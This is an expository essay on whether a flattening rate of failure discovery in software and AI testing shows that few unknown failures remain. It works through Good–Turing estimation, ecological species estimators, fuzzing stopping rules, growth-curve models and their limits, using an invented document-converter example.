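# Whether a flattening rate of failure discovery shows that few unknown failures remain

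## The inference and its four claims

People use the convergence heuristic when they test a complex system and find new kinds of failure less and less often. They infer that the undiscovered failures must be few or unimportant, and therefore pose little risk. Software testers reason this way when they end a round of testing, and a similar question arises in safety standards for automated driving, about situations that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous. Ecologists faced a version of the problem earlier, when they asked how many species a collector had missed.

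The inference is partly right. A team whose tests still find a new failure every hour has good reason not to ship, and a team whose tests now find few new failures is in a better position, other things being equal. But the conclusion combines several claims about different things, and a period of testing with few new failures supports some of them much more strongly than others.

### A worked example

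An invented example helps distinguish the statements. A company writes a program that converts documents from one file format to another. Its test team runs the program on 10,000 documents and finds 40 kinds of failure. The team finds 22 of them in the first 1,000 tests, 17 more in the next 8,000, and one more in the last 1,000. Eight of the 40 kinds appear exactly once in the whole run, and four appear exactly twice.

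A *failure kind* is a class of failures that testers count as one discovery, however often it occurs. If the converter drops the footnotes from 300 documents, the team records one kind, not 300. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, a framework that treats software testing as a search for species, lets the tester decide where one kind ends and the next begins. The tester may group two inputs because they send the program down the same path, or because they expose the same memory error. For AI systems, whose failures are hard to list in advance, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest among other options counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have dealt with it. The choice affects the numbers. If the converter team had counted all crashes as one kind, it might well have found fewer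 than 40 kinds, and it would probably have stopped finding new ones sooner.

The *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct kinds found so far against the amount of testing. Its slope is the *discovery rate*, the number of new kinds found per unit of testing. In the example, this rate falls from 22 per thousand tests to one. A stretch where the slope is close to zero is a *plateau*.

The *test distribution* gives the probability that the testing procedure produces each input or situation. The *operational profile* gives the corresponding probabilities for real use. Suppose the team took its 10,000 documents from the company's own archive, where short English letters are common and 900-page contracts with Arabic footnotes are very rare. If the customers turn out to be law firms in Cairo, the test distribution and the operational profile will differ greatly.

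### What "converged" might mean

When the team leader announces that testing has converged, she may have any of four claims in mind:

- The next-test claim: the next test will rarely show a new failure kind.
- The count claim: few failure kinds remain undiscovered.
- The encounter claim: users will rarely meet an undiscovered failure.
- The harm claim: the expected harm from undiscovered failures is small.

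Only the claim about the next test is close to what the team observed. The last 1,000 tests revealed one new kind of failure, and the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests, gives a similar rate of 8 in 10,000. The estimate applies to the next test only if the team picks document 10,001 the way it picked the others and feeds it to the same program.

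The count claim needs a premise about how rare the undiscovered kinds are. Suppose the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is 8 in 10,000. Eight undiscovered kinds, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per test, would produce that figure. So would 8,000 undiscovered kinds with a chance of 1 in ten million each, and the last 1,000 tests would have looked much the same in either case. To conclude that few kinds remain, one has to rule out the possibility of many very rare ones, for instance by assuming that all kinds are about equally easy to find.

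The assumption that every finding is equally likely to turn up in a run failed in *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that search for bugs. *PROBE* fitted a statistical model based on this assumption, which implied a total pool only slightly larger than the set of findings already in hand. Yet increasing the number of GPT-5.6 Luna runs from five to ten raised the number of distinct findings from 5,689 to 7,472. These findings are agents' reports and may not all be real bugs. The count also rose by almost a third, so discovery had not levelled off, and the case is stronger evidence against the equal-probability assumption than against drawing conclusions from a curve that has gone flat.

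For the encounter claim, the team needs a premise that connects the test distribution with the operational profile, because a failure that occurs in one archive document in a million may occur in one Cairo contract in fifty. The number of undiscovered kinds of failure matters less for this claim than one might expect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out that one bug on the login page can affect more people than ten bugs in a settings menu that hardly anyone opens. So either the count claim or the encounter claim can be true while the other is false.

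They also propose a method that skips the counting. If each test is a report from a beta tester who uses the product as later customers will, then the chance that the next report shows a new failure is also the chance that the next user meets one. They say this method needs no operational profile. It seems fairer to say that the team no longer has to write the profile down but still has to assume that its beta testers resemble its customers.

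"Rarely" also depends on volume. If customers convert a million documents a day, and those documents are like the ones in the archive, a chance of 8 in 10,000 means about 800 encounters a day with failures the team never saw.

A decision to release usually depends on the harm claim, which the data support least directly. *Residual risk* is the expected harm in use from failures that testing has not found. For a single use of the product, it equals Σ *qᵢhᵢ*, where *qᵢ* is the probability that undiscovered kind *i* occurs in that use and *hᵢ* is the harm it does. The discovery curve does not measure *h*. It counts a misplaced line break and a swap of two parties' bank details as one kind each. The team knows how bad its 40 known kinds are, but it needs a separate reason to believe that the undiscovered kinds are no worse, and their rarity does not provide one. If 799 of the 800 daily failures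 shift a margin and the remaining one puts a confidential clause into a stranger's file, that one may account for nearly all the harm.

The field's vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter in the textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a vulnerability not yet found, but its closing list of lessons uses the same term for the probability that an undiscovered bug exists. These probabilities can differ enormously, and neither takes harm into account. For example, the next input may have a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing a bug even when it is practically certain that the program contains one.

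### Butterflies, ciphers and growth curves

An early study of butterflies distinguished the next-test claim from the count claim. A. Steven Corbet of the British Museum had a collection of 620 species of Malayan butterflies, 118 of them with a single specimen and 74 with two. Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, looked for the mathematical pattern behind such collections. R. A. Fisher, the statistician, proposed that the expected number of species with *n* specimens is α*xⁿ*/*n*, where *x* is slightly below one and α measures how rich in species the population is. In a large collection, the species with one specimen then outnumber those with two by about two to one, those with three by about three to one, and so on. Fisher wrote that a collection by itself gives "no indication of the number of species which are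 not found in it".

C. B. Williams's work on moths provides what is in effect an early plateau. Between 1933 and 1936 he ran a light trap at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in Hertfordshire, and caught 15,609 moths of 240 species in the families he analysed. Under Fisher's formula, a large sample of *N* individuals contains about α ln(*N*/α) species, so each doubling of the catch adds the same number of species, here about 28, and takes twice as long as the doubling before. Using the fitted formula, Williams projected 340 species after 50 years of trapping and 365 after 100. Anyone who watched only the last decades of such a trap would think the work nearly done, since the second 50 years would add only 25 species. But naturalists had already recorded 461 species of the same families in the county, a number Williams calculated the trap would need almost 1,000 years to reach.

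Williams also tried a second trap, on a roof about 400 yards from the field trap, above gardens and more mixed vegetation. Over the same autumn weeks, the field trap caught 40 species of one moth family and the roof trap caught 58. The roof trap also caught more moths, but even allowing for that, he judged that it probably drew on a richer set of species. In testing terms, the trap's position is part of the test distribution.

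During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked at Bletchley Park on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each key was a group of three letters that the operator chose from a book, and operators chose some groups far more often than others. According to The Fuzzing Book, Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current message's group was one he had seen before. Good later published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), where he described it in terms of animal species and credited Turing with its most interesting formula. The method gives the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. Good thus made the next-test claim but largely avoided the count claim, remarking that for the most part he would not attempt to estimate how many species the sample had missed.

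Software engineers later tried to estimate how many defects remain. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the main family of methods, software reliability growth models, with the model of Goel and Okumoto as the classic case. The engineer fits a curve to the record of failures over time, extends it to an eventual total, and subtracts the defects already found. Another approach borrows capture–recapture from ecology. Several inspectors search independently, and the overlap among their findings is used to estimate how many defects all of them missed. In a growth model, the extra premise is that the chosen curve is the right one. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* objects that nobody can justify extending the curve without its true equation, and that an assumed power law is not a good enough reason to give a manager who is asked for two million dollars of further fuzzing. Böhme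 brought the ecologists' estimators to fuzzing in 2018, and he estimates the probability of a new discovery separately from the total number of species.

### Rules for stopping and for release

In fuzzing, people mostly apply the heuristic out of habit. A fuzzer can generate inputs forever, so somebody has to decide when to stop it, and Böhme describes that decision as mostly a judgement call that takes experience and guesswork. Microsoft made the heuristic an explicit rule. An older version of its Security Development Lifecycle, the company's rules for building secure software, required at least 500,000 fuzzing iterations for programs that read files, with at least 250,000 of them since the last bug above a set level of severity. For Windows CE and Xbox, Microsoft required 100,000 iterations free of such bugs. The converter team, with 10,000 tests and a new kind of failure among the last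 thousand, would fall far short of both requirements.

The figure of 500,000 also appears in a study that three Microsoft engineers presented in 2008. They analysed fuzzing results for more than 250 file parsers in Windows Vista and, according to Microsoft, 500,000 iterations appeared to be enough to produce at least one crash in most cases. This finding concerns how soon the first crash occurs. It does not show how many more follow, which a team would want to know before relying on the number for a release.

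The decision to switch off a fuzzer and the decision to ship a product rely on different claims. When Böhme wrote, Google's OSS-Fuzz service gave more than 50 open-source projects roughly equal shares of machine time, although some campaigns stopped making progress within hours and others kept making discoveries for days. Moving machines from the stalled campaigns to the productive ones requires little more than the next-test claim and a judgement about what machine time is worth. An engineer who ships the programs from the stalled campaigns on the same evidence also relies on the harm claim.

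Li and colleagues propose an explicit release rule for AI systems. After each test, the developer recalculates an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a failure unlike any seen so far. Once the bound drops below a threshold chosen beforehand, the developer can stop testing and release the system. The basic version assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution as deployment tasks, which makes the next-test claim and the encounter claim equivalent. An extension covers the case where the distributions differ. Severity affects the rule only through the developer's decision about what counts as a failure, so a leaked password and a badly named file have equal weight if both count.

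## What a falling discovery rate measures

The next-test claim is the strongest part of the convergence heuristic, and it follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each test of the document converter shows at most one kind of failure, that kind *i* appears in a test with probability *pᵢ*, and that the team draws its tests independently from one fixed test distribution. Then kind *i* stays hidden through *n* tests with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. It stays hidden that long and then appears on the very next test with probability *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Adding up over all kinds gives the chance that test *n* + 1 shows a new one:

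Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

The *missing mass* is the total probability of the failure kinds that the team has not yet seen, which is the chance that the next test, drawn the same way as the earlier ones, shows a new kind. It differs from one run of 10,000 documents to another because different rare kinds turn up by chance. The sum above is its average over all the runs the team might have had.

The sum is also the expected slope of the discovery curve. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives the expected number of distinct kinds found after *n* tests as Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ], and one further test raises that number by Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. So a low discovery rate means a low chance of a new failure on the next test, as long as the tests are independent and neither the tests nor the program changes.

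The fall itself carries little information. Every term in the sum shrinks as *n* grows, so the expected discovery rate falls for any program, whether it has 40 kinds of failure or 40 million. The useful information is how low the rate is and how many tests it took to get there. A kind of failure that occurs once in 1,000 tests has about one chance in 22,000 of never appearing in the team's 10,000 tests. That chance rises to 37% for a kind that occurs once in 10,000 tests, and to 99% for one that occurs once in a million.

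### Why kinds seen once predict the next discovery

The team does not know the probabilities, so it cannot calculate the sum. The Good–Turing estimator approximates the sum by dividing the number of *singletons*, the kinds of failure seen exactly once so far, by the number of tests.

This works because the tests are independent draws from one distribution, so each was equally likely to come last. Each result can be set aside and compared with the other 9,999. If it is a kind of failure that they do not contain, that test would have made a discovery had it come last. This is true only of the eight tests that showed singletons, so 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%, is a fair estimate of how often a last test makes a discovery. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses the same approach in its derivation, averaging over all *n* left-out tests to reduce the variance, because a single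 one gives a very crude estimate.

At a rate of 0.08%, the team should expect one new kind of failure in about 1,250 further tests. The last 1,000 tests gave a similar rate, 0.1%, but that figure depends on a single discovery, whereas the Good–Turing estimate uses the whole run. One more discovery in those 1,000 tests would have raised the rate to 0.2%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero.

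The Fuzzing Book checks the estimator on a simulation of the Enigma problem. After 2,000 simulated messages, 802 of the three-letter groups had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.401 for the probability that the next message uses a new group. In 1,000 further messages, drawn without updating the record, the proportion using a group absent from the first 2,000 was 0.412. This is an easy case because only 1,009 of the 17,576 possible groups had appeared, so new ones were still turning up often and there were hundreds of singletons to count, whereas a team on a plateau has few.

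The estimator is slightly too high on average. Leaving out one test leaves *n* − 1, so its expected value is Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 tests. One more test can only reduce the missing mass. Subtracting the expected missing mass after *n* tests gives the average error:

Σ *pᵢ*²(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) gives this error as 1/*n* times the expected total probability of the singletons. That total cannot exceed one, so the error is at most 1/*n*, or 0.01 percentage points for the converter.

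The actual figure is probably far smaller. McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000) estimates the total probability of the singletons from the number of kinds seen twice. The team has seen four kinds twice, which puts that probability at about 0.0008 and the average error at about 8 in 100 million. McAllester and Schapire note that one could subtract such a correction, but they see no significant gain in going much further, because the random error is so much larger.

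A single document can trigger two failures at once. The sum is then the expected number of new kinds of failure in the next test, which is at least as large as the chance of finding any. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) extends the estimator to this case and gives a confidence interval that holds for any sample size and any set of probabilities.

### An average is not a guarantee

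Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the share of singletons, kinds of defect reported only once, a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an unseen defect. They imagine an urn with some ordinary kinds of defect and a reservoir of countless other kinds, each extremely rare. If every singleton comes from the reservoir, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reservoir's probability is the number of singletons divided by the number of reports. Some singletons are ordinary kinds that happened to turn up once, so attributing them all to the reservoir can only raise the estimate.

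That is correct for the average over many samples. But a developer has only one sample, in which chance can lower the estimate by more than the inflation raises it. If the reservoir has a total probability of 1 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 tests will miss it entirely 37% of the time, and it then adds nothing to the estimate.

Their simulations show how often this matters. Each report named one of 20 defects with equal probability, and they compared the estimate with the true missing mass over many samples.

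| Reports | Mean estimate | Mean true value | Samples in which the estimate reached the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2928 | 0.2766 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.0809 | 0.0765 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.0063 | 0.0059 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 100% |

The mean estimate is never below the mean true value, as the formula requires. But at 25 reports, the supposed upper bound was below the true value in 47% of samples.

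The 89% at 100 reports is less reassuring than it looks, because in about 89% of those samples the reports had already covered all 20 defects. The true value was then zero, and no estimate could fall below it. In the other samples, at least one defect was missing, so the true value was at least 0.05. An estimate that high requires five singletons among the 100 reports, and the average was fewer than one. The estimate was therefore nearly always too low when a defect remained to be found. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error from the published inequalities.

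McAllester and Schapire proved the first such inequality. Whatever the underlying probabilities, with confidence 1 − *δ* the missing mass is at most

*G* + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/*δ*)/*n*)

where *G* is the Good–Turing estimate. For 95% confidence *δ* is 0.05, and with 10,000 tests the margin comes to 9.2 percentage points. The team's estimate is 0.08%, and its guaranteed upper limit is about 9.3%.

Bubeck and colleagues have a tighter version. They were looking for dangerous events in power grid simulations, where most events are harmless, so they count only the dangerous ones. This approach suits a test run in which most documents convert correctly. Their margin is (1 + √2) √(ln(4/*δ*)/*n*), which lowers the limit to about 5.1%, still 64 times the estimate. At a million archive-like documents a day, the guarantee allows up to about 51,000 daily encounters with unseen kinds of failure, while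 the estimate implies 800.

The inequality doesn't show that the real figure is near 5%, because it has to hold for every possible set of probabilities, including some that look nothing like the team's data. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) uses a less severe measure, the mean squared error, and shows that for large *n* it is at most about 0.62/*n* for any distribution. For the converter, that corresponds to a typical error of no more than 0.8 percentage points. The worst case behind this limit has far more singletons than the team found. With the team's counts of eight singletons and four kinds seen twice, the same expression gives a typical error of about 0.04 percentage points.

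So 0.08%, give or take 0.04 percentage points, is a reasonable working figure. It relies on the observed counts being close to their expected values, which the team cannot prove.

Ben-Hamou and colleagues offer an intermediate bound. Their inequalities are tighter when the tests show few distinct kinds, as here. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) describes their result as the best earlier bound of its type. With the team's counts in place of the unknown expected values, the 95% limit is a little over half a per cent. A stricter calculation would also allow for error in those counts and would give a higher limit.

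More testing narrows the margin, but slowly. Under Bubeck and colleagues' inequality, the team would need about 40 million tests to bring the margin down to 0.08 percentage points. By then the estimate would probably have fallen so far below 0.08% that the margin would again be many times larger than the estimate.

### Why no method can guarantee relative accuracy

These margins all limit the absolute difference between the estimate and the truth, but for rare failures people usually care about the ratio. An error of 0.01 percentage points hardly matters if the true value is 5%, but if the true value is one in a million, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

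Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator can reliably estimate the total probability of unseen outcomes to within an arbitrarily small relative error for every distribution. For some fixed relative error, every estimator has a distribution on which it exceeds that error at an endless series of ever larger sample sizes, with a probability that does not shrink towards zero.

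The proof builds two situations that produce the same data. In both, failure kinds come in pairs, and each pair is half as likely as the pair before it. Within a pair, one kind has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters, but the team does not know which is which. The tests have shown every kind in the earlier pairs, one kind from the current pair, and none from the later pairs. The later pairs together have the same probability as the current pair, which we can call one unit. The missing mass is therefore 1.75 units if the kind observed from the current pair is the less likely one, and 1.25 units if it is the more likely one.

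The team's data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same answer, and in at least one case that answer is wrong by a sixth or more. A long enough run settles the matter for that pair, since the team would eventually see both kinds often enough to tell them apart, but the same ambiguity then arises with a rarer pair. Mossel and Ohannessian show that as the sample size keeps doubling, the ambiguous sample still comes up with a probability of at least 2 in 10,000 at each size.

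Those numbers are small, and the authors say they did not seriously try to improve them. The theorem shows that an engineer who promises a given relative accuracy must be assuming something about the rare kinds, whether or not she says so. It does not show that estimates of the missing mass are usually bad.

One sufficient assumption is that there are a great many rare kinds. Mossel and Ohannessian cite a result of Ben-Hamou and colleagues that the relative error of the Good–Turing estimator shrinks towards zero if the expected number of singletons grows without limit as testing continues. The number grows this way for *heavy-tailed* distributions, where the probabilities fall off slowly from the common kinds to the rare ones, as word frequencies often do. It does not when each kind is half as likely as the one before, because a run of any length then has on average only about 1.4 singletons.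 Many runs have none, and the estimator then gives zero even though the missing mass is above zero.

Even with heavy tails, accuracy can improve slowly. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that the relative error shrinks roughly as *n* to the power −*α*/2, where *n* is the number of tests and *α* lies between zero and one and is larger for heavier tails. If *α* is one half, halving the error takes 16 times as many tests.

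The team could also estimate the missing mass if it knew that the probabilities followed a geometric pattern, with each kind of failure a constant fraction as likely as the one before. It would estimate that fraction from the kinds it has seen and use it to calculate the missing mass. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that this works. But the team would then be using common failures to infer how likely the rare ones are, and its tests can do little to show whether the pattern continues beyond the kinds it has found.

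The convergence heuristic relies on a plateau in discoveries, but the Good–Turing estimate is most accurate relative to its size when singletons are plentiful, which is when tests are still finding new failures at a good rate. On a plateau, the estimate is reassuringly low but depends on a handful of singletons. The converter team has eight, and the typical error is already half the estimate. With no singletons, the estimate would be zero, which the team should not believe.

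### Program behaviours as species

Software testers had little use for these results until they had a way to count. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer is used in the security certification of medical devices. The scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or what chance of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable, and left the decision to each security researcher.

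In practice, a fuzzer may run for days without finding a failure. An estimator that counts only failures then has no singletons to count and returns zero. Böhme's species-discovery framework avoids this by counting behaviours as well as failures. A test input corresponds to a captured animal, and the set of all inputs the fuzzer can generate corresponds to the forest. An input's species might be the path it takes through the code, together with whether the program crashed.

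If the fuzzer has never caused a crash, then any crash would be a new species. The chance that the next input crashes the program therefore cannot exceed the chance that it reveals a new species, which the Good–Turing estimator can estimate. This estimate may be far higher than the actual chance of a crash, since most new paths are harmless, but it does not fall to zero just because the fuzzer has found no crashes.

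Böhme's main example is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, there were 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, and the estimate had dropped to about 0.8 in a million. The expected wait for a new path had risen from a minute and a half to 15 minutes. AFL found no crashes during the week.

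AFL's own display shows the time since the last new path, which was about 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. A researcher who relied on it might have stopped the run at 12 hours but continued it at 24, even though the run was more productive at 12. Böhme found that the discovery rate implied by the latest gap between discoveries could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. Even the median of the last 11 gaps gave rates that swung by one to three orders of magnitude. The Good–Turing estimate is clearly better than the time since the last discovery, which is roughly what testers rely on when they say that nothing new has turned up for a while.

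Böhme also describes the estimate as a statistical guarantee that vulnerabilities are absent with a certain likelihood, but the estimate alone does not justify that claim. Even if AFL's inputs were independent draws, the 95% margin of Bubeck and colleagues after 124.8 million inputs would be about 0.045 percentage points, or roughly 600 times the estimate. The inputs are not independent, because AFL uses earlier results to choose later ones. Böhme's experiments support the estimate better. He ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimator's bias fell and its precision rose as inputs accumulated.

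Independence also fails when one test changes the program's state for the next. In Böhme's example, entering "1+1" twice in a calculator without clearing it produces "1+11+1", so the second test does not repeat the first. He recommends restoring the program and its whole environment to the same state before each test. The estimate also covers only the kinds of failure that the testing tool can detect. A tool that detects memory errors will miss an input that gives an attacker administrator rights without causing a memory error.

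Böhme recounts an older objection, made by John Rushby in 1992, that there is little justification for extrapolating from the software inputs tested to the rest. Rushby argued that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical systems behave continuously, so the results for one load are evidence about similar loads. In software, changing one character of an input can send a program down a completely different path. Böhme answers that modern statistical methods do not need continuity.

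His answer holds for the next-test claim. The Good–Turing estimator is used to estimate how often a random draw will produce something outside the known kinds, and random sampling justifies that estimate as continuity justifies predictions about the bridge. The estimator does not predict what the program will do with any particular untested input, so Rushby's point still applies to such predictions.

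Böhme also considers a critic who writes a program with a branch that almost no input reaches and asks how any sample could reveal what happens there. He replies that the typical program is not like that. But the claim about the next test can hold even if some programs are, because a branch reached by one input in a trillion adds only one in a trillion to the missing mass.

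## Why a low rate does not give the number of unknown failures

The converter's missing mass of 0.08% can come from eight undiscovered failure kinds with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each or, as noted earlier, from 8,000 kinds with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. The difference appears only with much more testing:

| Further tests | Expected discoveries if 8 kinds remain | Expected discoveries if 8,000 kinds remain |
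|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 761 |

If the team doubled its testing so far, it would expect five discoveries in the first program and eight in the second, but either program could easily produce either number by chance. A million further tests would almost certainly reveal every remaining kind of failure in the first program. In the second, they would leave more than 7,200 kinds undiscovered, and the discovery rate would have fallen by only a tenth.

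The number of unknown failures matters when planning repairs. Suppose customers convert a million documents like those in the archive each day, and the company repairs each kind of failure as soon as one customer has met it. The first program would fail eight more times and then stop failing. The second would fail about 761 times on the first day and 689 on the second. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) draws the same contrast for security. If few vulnerabilities remain, paying people to find and remove them is reasonable. If many remain, the money is better spent on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can tolerate attacks.

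### A minimum without a maximum

Ecologists often estimate the number of unseen species with a formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984:

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. The converter team has seen eight kinds of failure once and four kinds twice, so the formula gives 64/8 = 8 undiscovered kinds, for a total of 48.

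Based on the kinds seen twice, the eight kinds seen once have a combined probability of about 0.0008, or 1 in 10,000 each on average. If the undiscovered kinds were equally common, eight of them would make up the missing mass of 0.0008. But kinds not seen in 10,000 tests tend to be rarer than kinds seen once, and the rarer they are, the more of them it takes to reach the same total, so eight is a minimum.

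More exactly, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unseen kinds is at least (*n* − 1)/*n* times E[*f*₁]²/(2E[*f*₂]), where E is the average over all the runs the team might have had. The two sides are equal only if all kinds have the same probability. In a single run the estimate can exceed the true number, because it depends heavily on *f*₂. The team would have estimated 16 undiscovered kinds if *f*₂ had been 2 instead of 4, and 4 undiscovered kinds if it had been 8.

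The four kinds seen twice are consistent with the larger population. A kind with a probability of 1 in 10 million would hardly ever appear twice in 10,000 tests, but more common kinds could account for all four. If eighteen kinds each had a probability of 3 in 10,000, on average about four would be seen twice and three would be seen once. The 8,000 very rare kinds would add about eight seen once, for an expected total of eleven. The team found eight, and chance could easily explain the difference.

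No formula can give a maximum for the number of unknown kinds of failure without further assumptions. Suppose a method meant for any program nearly always gives a limit of 50 remaining kinds for the converter. Suppose also that the converter had 51 more kinds, with a combined probability of one in a million per test. In about 99% of runs, 10,000 tests would trigger none of them, so the results would be the same as before and the method would give the same limit, which would now be wrong. The same argument works for 51 million extra kinds with the same combined probability.

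A lower limit on the probability of each failure kind would be enough to bound the number of unknown kinds. If no kind is rarer than 1 in 100,000, a missing mass of 0.0008 can include at most 80 kinds. If the limit is 1 in 10 million, the same missing mass can include up to 8,000. The engineer has to justify the limit from knowledge of the program, because 10,000 tests provide almost no information about kinds that rare.

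Spring doubts that there is a useful upper limit on the number of security flaws. He relies on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It shows that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and a complete list of vulnerabilities would require such decisions. He also points out that a vulnerability is a way of violating a security policy, and that policies differ between organisations and change over time, so the number of vulnerabilities does not depend on the code alone. For example, a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks is vulnerable if its owner meant it for local use, but is working correctly if its owner meant it to be public.

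Spring concludes that he has no reason to believe that undiscovered vulnerabilities are not "essentially unlimited in practice". The theorem supports only the weaker claim that no general method can certify that a program has no vulnerabilities left. A particular program may still have few or none, and Spring accepts that specialised tools can identify specific properties in specific types of system. His argument is a good reason to distrust a low estimate of how many remain, but it gives less support to a very high one.

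### Curves that agree until someone extends them

In Goel and Okumoto's reliability growth model, the expected number of kinds found after *t* tests is

*a*(1 − *e*^(−*bt*))

where *a* is the total number of kinds and *b* is the probability of each. The curve levels off at *a*. John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto later proposed a logarithmic model, which can be written as

*k* ln(1 + *ct*)

where *k* and *c* are constants. Its slope, *kc*/(1 + *ct*), falls steadily towards zero, but the curve has no ceiling. Late in testing the slope is close to *k*/*t*, so each doubling of the number of tests adds about the same number of discoveries, as in Williams's projection for his moth trap.

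Both models fit the converter team's results. The table also includes a third model, in which 26 kinds each have a probability of about 1.5 in 1,000 and 22 kinds each have a probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Tests | Kinds the team found | Goel–Okumoto | Two groups | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 9,000 | 39 | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20,000 | – | 40 | 45 | 46 |
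| 100,000 | – | 40 | 48 | 58 |
| 1,000,000 | – | 40 | 48 | 77 |

Judged by the discovery curve alone, all three fit the data to within one kind of failure. The first implies that no kinds remain to be found, the second that eight remain, and the third that the number remaining is unlimited.

The singletons do rule out the first model. Under that model, every kind has a probability of about 8 in 10,000 and should have appeared about eight times in the run. The expected number of singletons is therefore about 0.1, but the team found eight. An engineer who keeps only the dates of first discoveries loses this evidence, because those dates don't show which kinds appeared only once.

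The other two models both predict eight singletons and four kinds seen twice. The logarithmic model is Fisher's series for butterflies with α equal to eight. The kinds seen three to eight times might separate the two models, since the logarithmic model predicts about nine of these and the two-group model about three. But even the full record is useless for telling the logarithmic model from a version of it that has no kinds rarer than 1 in 10 million. Both versions predict almost the same results for the 10,000 tests, but the number of undiscovered kinds is infinite in the original and about 50 in the altered version.

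Microsoft's derivation of the fuzzing curve explains why such ambiguities are common. If neither the program nor the fuzzer changes, and earlier results hardly affect later discoveries, the expected curve is a sum of Goel–Okumoto curves, one for each group of bugs with the same probability of being found. An analyst must infer these probabilities from the early part of the curve. Microsoft's analyst proposes using only a few groups. He found that one group fitted and extended real curves reasonably well, and that three fitted his data almost perfectly.

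Those fits are useful for planning the next stretch of fuzzing, but they are poor evidence about the total number of failures, because a sum of a few such curves always levels off, whatever the program contains. The three Microsoft engineers who studied the Vista file parsers also ran one fuzzer for 27 million iterations, and its curve did not flatten.

### How far ahead prediction can reach

It is possible to predict a limited stretch of the curve without choosing a growth model. Suppose the team multiplies its 10,000 tests by *t* to get the number of further tests. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin showed in 1956 that the expected number of new kinds is approximately

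*f*₁*t* − *f*₂*t*² + *f*₃*t*³ − …

where *f*₃ is the number of kinds seen three times, and so on. To see why, take a kind that should on average have appeared λ times so far. The chance that it has stayed hidden and then appears in the further tests is *e*^(−λ)(1 − *e*^(−λ*t*)). Expanding the bracket in powers of *t* gives terms that contain *e*^(−λ)λʲ/*j*!, the probability that the kind has appeared exactly *j* times. Adding up over all kinds, the observed counts can stand in for these probabilities.

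For 1,000 further tests, *t* is 0.1 and the first two terms give 0.8 − 0.04, or 0.76. Corbet had collected butterflies in Malaya for two years, and the alternating sum of his counts predicts 75 new species in another two years.

The series becomes unstable beyond a doubling because the powers of *t* grow faster than the counts shrink. For four more years in Malaya, *t* is two. The sum over species with up to 13 specimens each gives 8,388 new species. Adding the 12 species with 14 specimens changes the prediction to about minus 188,000, and adding the six species with 15 specimens happens to bring it back to 8,388.

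In 2016 Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu stabilised the series by cutting it off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. Their method can predict discoveries for up to roughly *n* log *n* further observations, where *n* is the number so far, and they proved that no method can predict substantially further for every population. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about nine, but the result doesn't specify the constant factor, so the converter team can predict discoveries only over some modest multiple of the tests it has already run. In the table above, the two-group and logarithmic models differ by one kind of failure at 20,000 tests and by ten at 100,000.

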